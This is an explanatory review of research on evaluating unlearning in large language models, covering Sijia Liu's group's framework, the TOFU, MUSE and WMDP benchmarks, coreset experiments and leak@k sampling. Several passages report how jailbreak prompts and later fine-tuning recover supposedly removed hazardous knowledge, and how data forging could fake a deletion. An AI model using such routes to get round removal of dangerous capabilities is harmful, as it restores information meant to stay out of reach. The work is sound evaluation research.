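# Sijia Liu on how to evaluate unlearning in large language models

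## What LLM unlearning is, and the tests Liu and his co-authors proposed

Sijia Liu is a computer scientist at Michigan State University who leads a group working on machine unlearning, the removal of data, knowledge or abilities from a trained model. He also lists an affiliation with IBM Research. Nearly all of his work on evaluating unlearning is co-authored.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text and can reproduce it, including text that is private, copyrighted or dangerous. The exact remedy is to remove that text and retrain the model from scratch, but doing this for every objection costs too much for a large model. LLM unlearning is a cheaper substitute in which a developer changes the finished model so that it loses the chosen material and keeps everything else. The demand for unlearning is partly legal. European law gives people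 a right to have their data erased, and the US Federal Trade Commission called for the destruction of a WW International weight-loss app because its underlying model held illegal health information from children.

It is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed anything from a model. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, proposes a framework for testing this. The paper, by fourteen authors, is a review and an argument. It reports no new measurements, and the experiments it relies on come from earlier work, some of it by Liu's own group.

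### The objective, and two ways of pursuing it

Most unlearning methods start from two collections of examples. The forget set (D_f) defines what the model should lose, and the retain set (D_r) stands for what it should keep. The forget set need not come from the model's actual training data. Someone who wants to remove a concept may write examples of it, generate them, or extract them from the model itself, so the forgetting has to spread from those examples to others like them. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as a sum of a forget loss and a weighted retain loss:

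minimize over θ: [average over D_f of ℓ(y_f | x; θ)] + λ × [average over D_r of ℓ(y | x; θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and x is a prompt. The response the developer wants after unlearning is y_f, and y is the ordinary response to a retain-set prompt. The loss ℓ is high when the model assigns the given response a low probability. The number λ, zero or larger, sets how much the retain set counts, and it is zero when there is no retain set.

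Choosing y_f is difficult. To make a model forget Harry Potter, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained it on generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Liu and colleagues object that this makes forgetting hard to distinguish from making things up. Training the model to answer "I don't know" avoids that problem, but the model can start giving the same answer to questions unrelated to the target.

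Another method, gradient ascent, does without y_f and instead raises the loss on the original answers. The loss can rise without limit, and the model may end up producing gibberish. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a fix called NPO, adapted from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which here are the answers in the forget set. Its loss depends on the ratio between the probability that the model now gives such an answer and the probability that the original model gave it. The loss flattens as this ratio nears zero, so training changes the weights less once the answer has become unlikely.

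Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. On forget-set text, RMU pushes the model's internal representations towards a random vector, so that the later layers get little usable information. A second loss term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to what they were.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

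Most experiments in this field use at least one of three benchmarks, which differ in what the model must forget and what counts as success.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by using invented data. They had the language model GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers on each, and then fine-tuned models on this data (trained existing models a little further). The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the facts occur nowhere else, the researchers can make a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors.

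Their measure of forgetting starts with a "truth ratio" for each question. They divide the average probability the model gives to five false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, adjusting both for length. One sample question is about the genre of an invented author, with historical fiction as the right answer and romance as one of the false ones. A model that has retained this information gives historical fiction a higher probability than the false answers, so its ratio is low. The researchers then compare the distribution of ratios from the unlearned model with that from the reference model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They call the test's p-value "forget quality". Above 0.05, the usual threshold, the test does not detect a difference between the models. None of the four baseline methods reached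 that level when the task was to forget two authors. Even a pass would call for some caution, because two authors supply only forty questions and a small sample can hide a real difference.

Maini and colleagues measure utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. A single low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight scores were 0.9 and the ninth 0.05, the ordinary average would be about 0.81 and the harmonic mean about 0.31.

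Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text from BBC news articles collected after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. To measure verbatim memorization, they give the model the opening of a passage and score how much its continuation overlaps with the original. To measure knowledge, they score its answers to questions about the text in the same way. They also test for privacy leakage, which is whether an outsider can tell that the text was once in the training data. Utility is the question-answering score on the retain set, which for the books is a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the model has to forget the novels but keep the facts about them. The benchmark also tests what happens as forget sets grow and as removal requests arrive one after another.

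The results on news articles show why a reference model matters. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about the articles to be forgotten, and a model never trained on them scored 33.1, because some answers overlap with the truth by luck or general knowledge. NPO without any retain term reduced that score to 0, but it also reduced the score on the retain set from 55.2 to 0. A developer looking only at the forget score would have ranked this model above the one never trained on the articles.

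WMDP tests knowledge that a model acquired in its original training. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry whose answers could help someone do serious harm. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy, and lower accuracy counts as more forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows the common practice of using the papers and documents supplied with WMDP as the forget set, the Wikitext collection as the retain set, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as the measure of utility. There is no reference model, because nobody can find every passage in the training data from which a model might have learned some virology. A model that can no longer choose the right option may still be able to write out the answer.

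Researchers dispute whether this last kind of task counts as unlearning. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, would reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified dataset, with a retrained model as the standard, and would use other names for knowledge removal and refusal training. Liu and colleagues deliberately define the term broadly. They write that removing the influence of data matters most for intellectual property, while removing a capability matters more for safety. The disagreement affects the scoring. If the aim is to honour a deletion request, an unlearned model should score the same as the retrained model, such as 33.1 on those news questions. But matching the retrained model isn't enough to keep people from building weapons if that model could still work out the answers, so the sensible target there is a score no better than chance.

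### Effectiveness

Liu and colleagues assess unlearning by its effectiveness, utility and efficiency, and discuss effectiveness at most length. They begin with retraining, which remains their gold standard but is too expensive for the models people most want to fix. TOFU gets around this by using invented authors. Yao and colleagues (2024) instead use unseen text from a neighbouring domain, since a model's behaviour on unseen text approximates how a retrained model would handle the forget set. Liu and colleagues credit both approaches but still see a general need to measure how far the cheaper methods fall short of exact unlearning.

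Liu and his co-authors also say that forgetting should hold up on "hard" cases within the scope of what the model was meant to forget. Suppose a model has unlearned that an invented novelist was born in Lima. It may no longer answer the direct question but still answer a paraphrase of it. It may also answer a multi-hop question, which requires linking two facts, such as which country issued the novelist's birth certificate. Yong and colleagues (2023) showed that removing something using only English examples does not guarantee its removal in other languages. Later fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that developers thought they had trained away, and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, have recovered supposedly deleted information.

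Liu and colleagues link all of this to worst-case evaluation, which follows the same logic as security testing. A developer learns little from an average over easy questions if a single rephrasing gets the answer out. They also suggest building the attack into training as a two-player game, in which one side searches for prompts that recover the information and the other updates the model against them. This would take more computation, which they hope to limit by updating only the parts of the model that matter most for the target.

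The review's list of tests grew during revision. Liu and colleagues posted the first version on 13 February 2024 and the sixth and last on 6 December. TOFU was already out when the first version appeared, but WMDP came out in March and NPO in April, so they added their discussion of both in revision. They also added a reference to a March 2024 method from Liu's own group that looks for the worst-case forget set, the data that is hardest for a model to unlearn. MUSE followed in July and cites the review for insisting on a clearly defined scope.

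The remaining test of effectiveness is membership inference, which tries to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data. It usually relies on the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. The loss tends to be lower on text the model has trained on than on similar unseen text, so an unusually low loss suggests membership. Unlearning should raise the loss only to the level of unseen text. Lee and colleagues show that it can raise the loss too little, which leaves evidence of the original training, or too much. Too large a rise is evidence of unlearning, because a model would not have such a high loss on ordinary news prose unless someone had modified it.

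MUSE calculates privacy leakage from the attack's AUC, a score for which 0.5 means that the attack cannot separate forgotten articles from unseen ones, and values near 0 or 1 mean that it nearly always can. Privacy leakage is the unlearned model's AUC minus the retrained model's, divided by the retrained model's. On news, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47. The original model had an AUC near 0, which gave a leakage of −99.8%. NPO with ordinary training on the retain set had a leakage of +105.8%, which implies an AUC of about 0.97, so the attack could still separate the two groups nearly every time.

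Liu and colleagues want this kind of test but doubt the methods available for it. They cite Duan and colleagues (2024), who found that even the best membership attacks on LLMs are poor at telling text that was in the training data from text that was not. MUSE does not really contradict this, because its models had just been fine-tuned on the articles in question, which probably leaves a much clearer trace than seeing a passage during original training. A failed attack on a large commercial model would therefore be weak evidence that the data had gone. A developer could also cheat with a data forging attack, which involves showing that other batches of data would have produced nearly the same weights, and so claiming to have removed examples without changing the model. Later work cited in the review found that forged training runs may leave errors that differ from those of real ones, and Liu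 and colleagues regard the question as open.

### Utility

A model can score perfectly on forgetting by losing the ability to write sentences, so Liu and his colleagues also call for tests of what it should retain. Earlier studies mostly tested this with general language tasks or perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Liu and his colleagues want "hard" cases here too, meaning material just outside what the model must forget. For example, a model that has to unlearn economics should still know econometrics.

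Results from TOFU support them. Maini and colleagues made a model forget ten invented authors with a method that trains on both sets at once. The model's performance dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general world facts, so a test of world facts alone would have missed nearly all the damage.

More testing cannot settle the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should retain. In the earlier example, econometrics relies heavily on economic theory, so someone has to decide which questions belong on each side. The same is true of facts that imply one another. Liu and colleagues complain that earlier work often left this boundary undefined, and they admit that it is hard to draw for some targets. Until someone draws it, a correct answer to a borderline question could count as either a failure to forget or a success in retaining.

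Forgetting and utility trade off against each other, so neither score means much alone. Suppose a model starts with 58% on MMLU, and a developer tries two hypothetical unlearning methods. Method A brings WMDP accuracy down to 28% and MMLU down to 50%, while method B leaves them at 35% and 57%. Method A forgets more and method B preserves more utility, so the choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about misuse or about a weaker product. A third method that ended at 36% on WMDP and 49% on MMLU would be worse than both on both measures, and the developer could discard it. The methods that remain after such comparisons form a Pareto front. Maini and colleagues plot their results on two axes for the same reason, and trace how each method's results change during training. A single published result can mislead, because changing λ in the objective will often change the same method's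 balance between forgetting and utility.

### Efficiency

Unlearning exists because retraining takes so much computing, so an evaluation should also measure the resources unlearning itself uses. Studies most often report running time. Liu and colleagues add memory, and point out that techniques which update only a few weights save less memory than one might expect, because the machine still has to hold the whole model and pass the training signal back through it. They also consider what access a method requires, since many users can reach a model only through its inputs and outputs and so can't use methods that edit its weights.

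The computation needed for unlearning should also grow reasonably with the amount to be forgotten. TOFU allows it to rise only in proportion to the size of the forget set. MUSE measures how scale affects performance. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the retained performance of the methods they tracked declined. It also fell when they made the requests in sequence. Sequences are hard to avoid in practice, because a company with a 30-day legal deadline can't combine two deletion requests made 31 days apart.

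Earlier work often left at least one of these three headings untested. Liu and colleagues tabulate 21 entries, and the efficiency column reads "N/A" for eleven of them, including the papers that introduced NPO and WMDP. Yu and colleagues (2023), who reduced gender and profession bias, did not test utility. Kumar and colleagues (2022) did not test forgetting, but this matters less because their method retrains the affected part of the model, which ensures forgetting by construction. An asterisk marks four entries whose goal was to match a retrained model that was impractical to train. Even other reviewers were slow to take up the review's call for a standard evaluation pipeline. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still faulted the two surveys closest to it for lacking a detailed analysis of datasets and metrics.

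### Prompt-based methods and the Algorithm Card

Some methods add instructions or examples to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. They take little computation and work even when users can't access the weights. Liu and colleagues doubt that these methods produce "genuinely unlearned models". The information is still in the weights, and adversarial prompts can recover deleted facts, which suggests that changing the input will not reliably prevent the model from revealing them. Maini and colleagues call the approach a form of prompt engineering that gives no real protection under the right to be forgotten.

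The review includes an exception. Chris Yuhao Liu, one of its authors, and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a separate classifier spots prompts about the forgotten topic and corrupts them before the model processes them. Its outputs closely resembled those of a retrained model in tests on up to 100 models, the largest with more than 200 billion parameters. Sijia Liu and colleagues accept this as a likeness "in the output space instead of the model space". How much this distinction matters depends on who holds the model. A company that runs it on its own computers can apply the classifier to every prompt, and users see only the outputs. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the classifier.

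Liu and colleagues propose an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card" for developers who do carry out unlearning. It would record the parties involved, the data to be removed, the evaluation reports and how the developer did the work. A reader could then see, for example, that a developer had tested a claim of successful removal only with direct questions in English. The proposal is only an outline and does not settle who would check the entries. That omission matters if, as the forging attacks suggest, a developer can document a deletion that never took place.

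## Experiments on benchmark data: do WMDP, MUSE and TOFU set a hard enough task?

The 2024 review by Liu and colleagues raised the possibility of a "core forget set", a small part of the forget set that would be enough for unlearning by itself. Liu's group looked for one in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A coreset is a subset of training data that gives about the same result as the whole. The group reports that almost any small part of the forget set works as one on these benchmarks, and that a random 5% was usually enough.

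### The coreset study

Pal and colleagues ran RMU and NPO on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and on both parts of MUSE. They drew random subsets of 1%, 5% and 10% of each forget set, typically five times, and compared the results with unlearning on the full set. For WMDP, the full set was the first 600 articles in a source collection of about 25,000, so a 5% subset is 30 articles and a 1% subset is six. The model was Zephyr-7B-β, an open model with about seven billion parameters, which scored 58.48% on MMLU before unlearning.

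| Method and topic | WMDP accuracy before | After, full set | After, random 5% | MMLU, full set | MMLU, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.65 | 30.54 | 27.97 | 57.48 | 56.69 |
| NPO, biology | 64.65 | 25.89 | 27.53 | 52.20 | 54.12 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.49 | 26.43 | 26.68 | 57.85 | 57.89 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.49 | 31.81 | 32.81 | 56.79 | 57.23 |

With RMU on biology, 30 random articles lowered accuracy slightly more than all 600 did. The gap of 2.6 points is about one and a half times the standard deviation across the five draws, which is weak evidence that less data works better but good evidence that less data works about as well. RMU got strong results even with 1% of the data, while NPO needed about 5%. One hope in the review was that a smaller forget set would also preserve more of the model's other abilities. Only NPO on biology shows any sign of this,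 but with 10% subsets its MMLU score was 50.69%, lower than with the full set.

The subsets work only with longer training. RMU's default is one epoch, or one pass over the data, but with 1% of the articles it took more than 70 epochs to match the full set. Seventy passes over six articles process 420 articles, equivalent to 0.7 of a pass over all 600. The RMU runs in the table used 20 epochs on 5% of the data, which equals one full pass. Using a subset of WMDP therefore saves a developer little computing, but it leaves far fewer documents about dangerous biology to find and vet. With NPO on the Harry Potter books, using a subset did save some computing, since eight epochs on 5% of the text equal 0.4 of a full pass.

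Pal and colleagues also tested three alternatives to choosing subsets at random. One ranked examples by how strongly they influenced the model's weights during unlearning. Another grouped examples by their internal representations and chose those at a moderate distance from each group's centre. The third chose the text that the model seemed to have memorized best. With RMU and 5% of the biology set, these methods reduced accuracy to 27.41%, 26.22% and 30.52%, respectively, compared with 27.97% for random choice. Better selection could add little because random subsets had already brought accuracy within three points of guessing. Ranking examples would also help little if most subsets contain the information needed for unlearning.

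The group's explanation is that unlearning depends on keywords. They had OpenAI's o1 model mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease in the subsets, deleted all the other words, and ran RMU for 300 epochs on what was left. The keywords alone produced most of the drop in WMDP accuracy. A random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of the full set's keywords, which Pal and colleagues suggest is why so small a sample works. But the sample lacked the other 86% or so, so the damage must also spread to terms that were not in the unlearning data.

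They next asked whether the two kinds of unlearned model were alike inside. They averaged the weights of a subset-trained model, θ_c, and a model unlearned on the full set, θ_f:

θ(α) = α θ_c + (1 − α) θ_f, with α running from 0 to 1

WMDP accuracy stayed roughly constant across the whole range of blends, and almost perfectly constant for the 5% and 10% subsets. If training had led the models to quite different solutions, some of the blends would probably have scored much worse at forgetting. Pal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models share one solution, but it is somewhat weaker than that because both models started from the same weights and had only a short training run to drift apart. The test also tracked only one score, and two models can score the same without having lost the same facts.

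Their robustness checks gave mixed results. Jailbreak prompts raised accuracy by 21.75 points in the model unlearned on the full set and by 20.74 points in those unlearned on 5% of it. Fine-tuning on unrelated data undid more of the unlearning in the subset models. When the group trained NPO models on up to 600 school mathematics problems, the models that had unlearned biology from a subset regained that knowledge faster and to a greater extent than the full-set model. The difference was smaller for other combinations of topic and training data.

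### Redundant data or a blunt method?

Pal and colleagues infer that current forget sets contain a lot of redundancy and that the benchmarks may be easier than they look. Their measurements support this for WMDP accuracy straight after unlearning. But the fine-tuning result limits the inference, because the extra articles made forgetting last longer and so were not entirely redundant.

The MUSE results limit the coreset effect further. The effect was strong on the Harry Potter books, where RMU with 5% of the text reduced verbatim memorization from 99.56 to 4.01, slightly below the full-set result, and kept more of the knowledge in the retain set. The privacy test on news articles came out differently. Leakage there should be near zero, and the original model's was −98.7%. RMU brought it to 1.8% with the full set, but averaged −38.9% with random 10% subsets. NPO overshot to 107.4% with the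 full set and stayed at −99.6% with 10% subsets, no better than the original model. These results would be expected if membership inference depends on particular articles, because unlearning one article need not hide the fact that the model trained on another. The other 90% of the forget set is therefore not redundant for someone who has asked a company to delete a specific article. Pal and colleagues still count MUSE-News as support for the coreset effect, while noting the high variance of the random subsets.

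Another possible explanation is that the unlearning method is imprecise. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, took MMLU questions that an unlearned model should still be able to answer and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2". The original Zephyr model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near the level of guessing. Even without the swap, RMU had reduced accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the average over all subjects fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. If RMU trains a model to fail whenever the vocabulary of infectious disease appears, a few articles should be enough to produce that effect, however varied the rest of the forget set is. But RMU's particular method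 can't fully explain the effect, because NPO works on the probabilities of answers and shows it too.

Pal and colleagues hypothesize that the effect occurs because the examples in a forget set are correlated, and that it might shrink a lot if the examples were independent and identically distributed. No experiment in the paper varies the correlation. The wording is also doubtful, since independent draws from one narrow topic would still share most of their vocabulary, and a small sample would still represent the rest. The effect would depend instead on how different the examples are from each other. TOFU, which the study did not include, would allow a direct test, because its invented authors have separate biographies, and unlearning ten of them should leave a model able to answer questions about the other 190.

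Some results on TOFU suggest that the size of a forget set is a poor guide to difficulty. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) report that forgetting 5% of the authors was harder than forgetting 1% or 10%, and conclude that the choice of data matters too. With the larger of their two models, 5% was the hardest for all six methods on paraphrased text, but for only two of the six on the original wording.

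### The objections to TOFU and MUSE

Pal and colleagues left out TOFU because its main score, forget quality, is a p-value, which they say separates methods poorly above 0.1. A high p-value means only that the test found little sign of a difference between the model and the reference, and a higher one doesn't show that they are more alike. Even if a model matched the reference perfectly, repeated tests would give p-values scattered between 0 and 1. So a method that scores 0.8 hasn't clearly beaten one that scores 0.3.

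The other objection is that both benchmarks begin by fine-tuning a model on the text it will later have to forget, which harms its other abilities. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a paper from Liu's group for a February 2027 conference, compared models before and after this step on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, and reported substantial drops for both TOFU and MUSE-News. Any later measurement of general utility therefore starts from an already damaged model. Fan and colleagues chose WMDP partly because it needs no such step and partly because they wanted to study the removal of capabilities rather than of particular data.

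Competing methods can still be compared with each other despite the damage, because they all start from the same fine-tuned model. TOFU's reference model has also been through similar fine-tuning, so the damage matters less there too. But it leaves no reliable estimate of how much general ability an ordinary model would lose through unlearning.

The drawback of avoiding that problem is that WMDP lacks the simulated retraining that the review cited as a strength of TOFU. Suppose a model trained without any hazardous documents would score 40% on the biology questions by reasoning from ordinary textbooks. An unlearned model that scored 28% would then have lost legitimate knowledge, but nobody could tell from its WMDP score.

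### Two attempts to standardize evaluation on TOFU

Two other teams made the opposite choice. Wang and colleagues, whose framework is called UWC ("unlearning with control"), compared several metrics by attacking unlearned models and checking whether the scores before and after the attacks correlated. The best metric was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest exactly. If a model needs the first five tokens of a twenty-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75.

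UWC also helps compare methods when one forgets more and another preserves more. Wang and colleagues blend each unlearned model with the original until its extraction strength on the retained data is close to the original level, and then compare only the forgetting. In this comparison, some older variants of gradient ascent, with a retain term and careful tuning, did well against newer methods. Blending makes comparison easier, but the blended model that is scored will behave differently from the unblended model a developer might deploy. Blending also equalizes only one measure of retention, so other abilities may still differ.

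In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built software that supports all three benchmarks, but did their main comparisons on TOFU. They trained 30 small models on the target facts and 30 on similar data without those facts, then measured how well twelve metrics separated the two groups. They also tested the metrics on about 400 unlearned models by training the models further and compressing them. Extraction strength again performed best overall. TOFU's own truth ratio separated the two groups better but was less reliable in the later tests.

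Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods, using a reference model for comparison. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, scored 0.97 out of 1 for removing memorized answers but only 0.003 for privacy, because it had moved so far from the reference model. The reference model itself scored just 0.31 for removal. SimNPO, a version of NPO from Liu's group that drops the comparison with the original model, ranked first with an overall score of 0.53. RMU scored 0.52 and NPO 0.15. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 pulled down its overall score, which is a harmonic mean. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ranking schemes give very different orders, so SimNPO's narrow lead over RMU is weak evidence that it is the better method.

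### Questions that are too easy to separate

The criticism by Thaker and colleagues applies to TOFU as well as WMDP. Both benchmarks ask about forgotten and retained material in separate questions, so a method can do well just by detecting which questions concern forgotten material. To test this, they joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors often refused the whole pair. The pairing had much less effect on gradient ascent, which looks weaker on the standard test.

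They also built a filter that searches each question and answer for the names of the forgotten authors and returns an apology if it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions, without changing the model. On WMDP, they examined the first version of the classifier system by Chris Yuhao Liu and colleagues. The testing software puts a line naming the subject above each question, and the word "college" appeared there for many harmless questions but not for the hazardous ones. The classifier had learned to use that line, and its accuracy fell to 37% without it, worse than guessing between two classes. Thaker and colleagues recommend keeping some test questions hidden from developers. New questions in a different layout would have exposed the classifier's reliance on the subject line, but the name filter would pass any hidden test written in TOFU's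 format, where nearly every question or answer contains the author's full name.

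## Experiments on model outputs: multiple choice, free answers, repeated sampling and refusals

WMDP normally has the model answer multiple-choice questions by choosing a letter. Fan and colleagues compared this format with free written answers for twelve unlearning methods, and found that the two can give quite different results for the same model. They used the biology part of WMDP and the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sorted the methods into three families by what training does with the forget set.

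| Family | What training does | Entailment score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Makes the original answers less likely | GradDiff 0.03, NPO 0.02, SimNPO 0.00, NPO+SAM 0.00, NPO+IRM 0.00 |
| Representation misalignment | Disrupts the internal representations of forget-set text | RMU 0.16, RR 0.18, RMU+LAT 0.21, TAR 0.00 |
| Rejection-based | Teaches the model to refuse or profess ignorance | ELM 0.38, DPO 0.24, IDK+AP 0.07 |

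The entailment score is the share of free answers that imply the correct one. The original model scored 0.70.

### What a wrong letter can mean

Testing software usually scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and taking the most probable letter as its answer. Suppose the original model gives 60% to B, the right answer, and 20% to D, and that after unlearning D comes out highest. This could happen in several ways that all produce the same accuracy score. The model may have lost the knowledge and be guessing. Training may only have swapped the probabilities of B and D, so that the model still separates the two plausible options from the two poor ones. Or the model may now give nearly all its probability to nonsense, leaving D as the highest of four tiny probabilities.

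Fan and colleagues looked at these scores directly. NPO lowered the scores of all four letters to a similar level, well below that of the malformed text the model then produced. RMU kept the scores closer to their original values but changed the letters' order. This result doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge. On one sample question, both unlearned models switched from the right letter to the same wrong one, but the NPO model's written answer was a repeated fragment of nonsense, and the RMU model's was an irrelevant sentence.

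For the entailment score, a separate language model judges whether the correct answer follows from each free answer. For example, "The treaty was signed in Vienna in 1815" entails "The treaty was signed in Vienna", but it would not if "Vienna" in the first sentence were replaced with "Paris". The prompt includes two worked examples of the expected format, so that a badly formatted answer is less likely to be mistaken for forgetting. A larger judge and GPT-4o-mini gave the same broad pattern, with scores of 0.17 and 0.12 for RMU and 0.40 and 0.31 for ELM.

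A low score is still ambiguous. Gibberish doesn't imply the correct answer, so it scores near zero, which counts as almost perfect forgetting. NPO's 0.02 may therefore reflect broken writing more than lost knowledge of biology. Scores in the middle of the scale are also unclear. In the sample question, the original model's "free" answer began with an option letter and repeated that option's wording, which suggests that the prompt still listed the options. If so, a fluent model that guessed would score about 0.25, and ELM's 0.38 would be a sign of surviving knowledge, but RMU's 0.16 would not.

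The score should therefore be paired with a test of utility that also requires written answers. The clearest evidence comes from a second model, Qwen2.5-14B. The versions unlearned with NPO and RMU had similar accuracy on WMDP (36% and 32%), on MMLU (72% and 76%) and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test (51% and 53%). But on GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems need a worked solution, the RMU model scored 90% and the NPO model 0%, a difference the multiple-choice tests missed.

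NPO's entailment score on Qwen was 0.28, close to RMU's 0.34, so its near-zero scores on Llama are not a fixed property of the method. After NPO, the Qwen model could still produce correct answers about biology, but it could not finish a single mathematics problem. The case against multiple choice on Llama is also weaker than Fan and colleagues claim. They describe the two methods' multiple-choice utility as comparable, but in their compression tests the uncompressed WMDP models scored 46% on MMLU with NPO and 60% with RMU. That 14-point gap should worry a developer even without a test of written answers.

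When Fan and colleagues averaged each method's ranks for forgetting and utility in both formats, RMU came first. SimNPO was the best divergence-driven method and DPO the best rejection-based one. DPO looks poor on WMDP accuracy, but its scores on GSM8K and IFEval, which tests instruction following, stayed close to the original model's. An average of ranks ignores the size of the gaps between methods, so a developer can't use it to judge how much RMU's lead matters.

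### A look inside the models

Two models with the same accuracy may also differ in ways that no written answer would show. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) calculated how sensitive a model's loss on a text is to a small change in each weight, and how much unlearning altered these sensitivities. They did this for the forget text, neighbouring text that the model should retain, and general text.

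On Llama-3.1-8B, GradDiff reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by 55%, and a variant of RMU called Adaptive-RMU reduced it by 54%. But the pattern for general text shifted by 11.4% with GradDiff and by only 0.5% with Adaptive-RMU. This supports the complaint that methods with equal forgetting scores can change a model in very different ways. It is weaker evidence against multiple choice as a format, because GradDiff's accuracy on general MMLU questions also collapsed, so a second multiple-choice test would have revealed the problem.

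Internal and behavioural measurements give different results for neighbouring subjects. DPO shifted the internal pattern for neighbouring text by 17.8%, more than twice its shift for the forget text, yet accuracy on neighbouring questions fell by only 6.6%. Across the twelve methods tested, the internal and behavioural measures of selectivity were essentially uncorrelated. Ataee and Triantafillou allow that multiple choice may have missed real damage or that the internal changes may have done no harm, and they state that their measure does not show whether knowledge has gone. Results also vary with the model. RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B, but in Zephyr it shifted the pattern for neighbouring text at least as much as for the forget text.

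### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests take one answer per question and use greedy decoding, in which the model always adds its most probable next token. Chatbots normally sample from the probabilities instead, so the same question can bring different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what an unlearned model reveals to someone who samples k answers and keeps the most revealing one. Liu is a co-author. If S is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully an answer reveals the forgotten fact, then

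leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

One could estimate this by drawing exactly k answers and taking the highest score, but the result would be noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number, n, and ask how often a random k of them would include a leak. When each answer either leaks or does not, and c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose that one answer in ten leaks and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 126 of them avoid the leak, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. For graded scores, they apply the formula at every possible threshold and average the results.

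Averaging over samples would hide much of the problem. On TOFU, a model unlearned with NPO leaked on 19% of questions with greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. Questions that had seemed safe under greedy decoding leaked in about 11% of samples, but those that had leaked did so in only 62%, so the overall rate barely changed.

The main TOFU experiment used a small Llama model that had to forget 20 authors. It sampled 200 answers per question, without restricting unlikely tokens, and used the entailment score to determine what counted as a leak.

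| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The second row complicates this conclusion because the retrained model, which never saw the facts, still gave the right answer to most questions with 128 attempts. NPO exceeded the retrained model by only 0.123, a much smaller failure than its score of 0.745 suggests. BLUR-NPO, which gives one training goal priority over the other, leaked less than the retrained model.

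One question in MUSE asks for the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly the 666 to Hel. The answer is 669. With greedy decoding the retrained model produced a string of irrelevant codes, but the most revealing of its 64 samples gave 669. A model that has no information about the change might well produce numbers close to the old one, and 64 samples allow for many guesses. The retrained model also gave the right number of job cuts at Vodafone and the right amount of data stolen from a weapons-maker. A lucky guess seems less likely in those cases, and related articles may have helped.

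The natural baseline is therefore the retrained model's score on the same questions, with the same k and sampling settings. This baseline would also account for some of the judge's mistakes, which add up over repeated samples. If a judge wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless answers, 128 samples would produce at least one false alarm on about 72% of questions. In the main MUSE table, at k = 128, the original model scored 0.97 on overlap with the correct answer, NPO 0.94 and BLUR-NPO 0.79. The table has no retrained model, so it is hard to tell how much of this overlap comes from memory.

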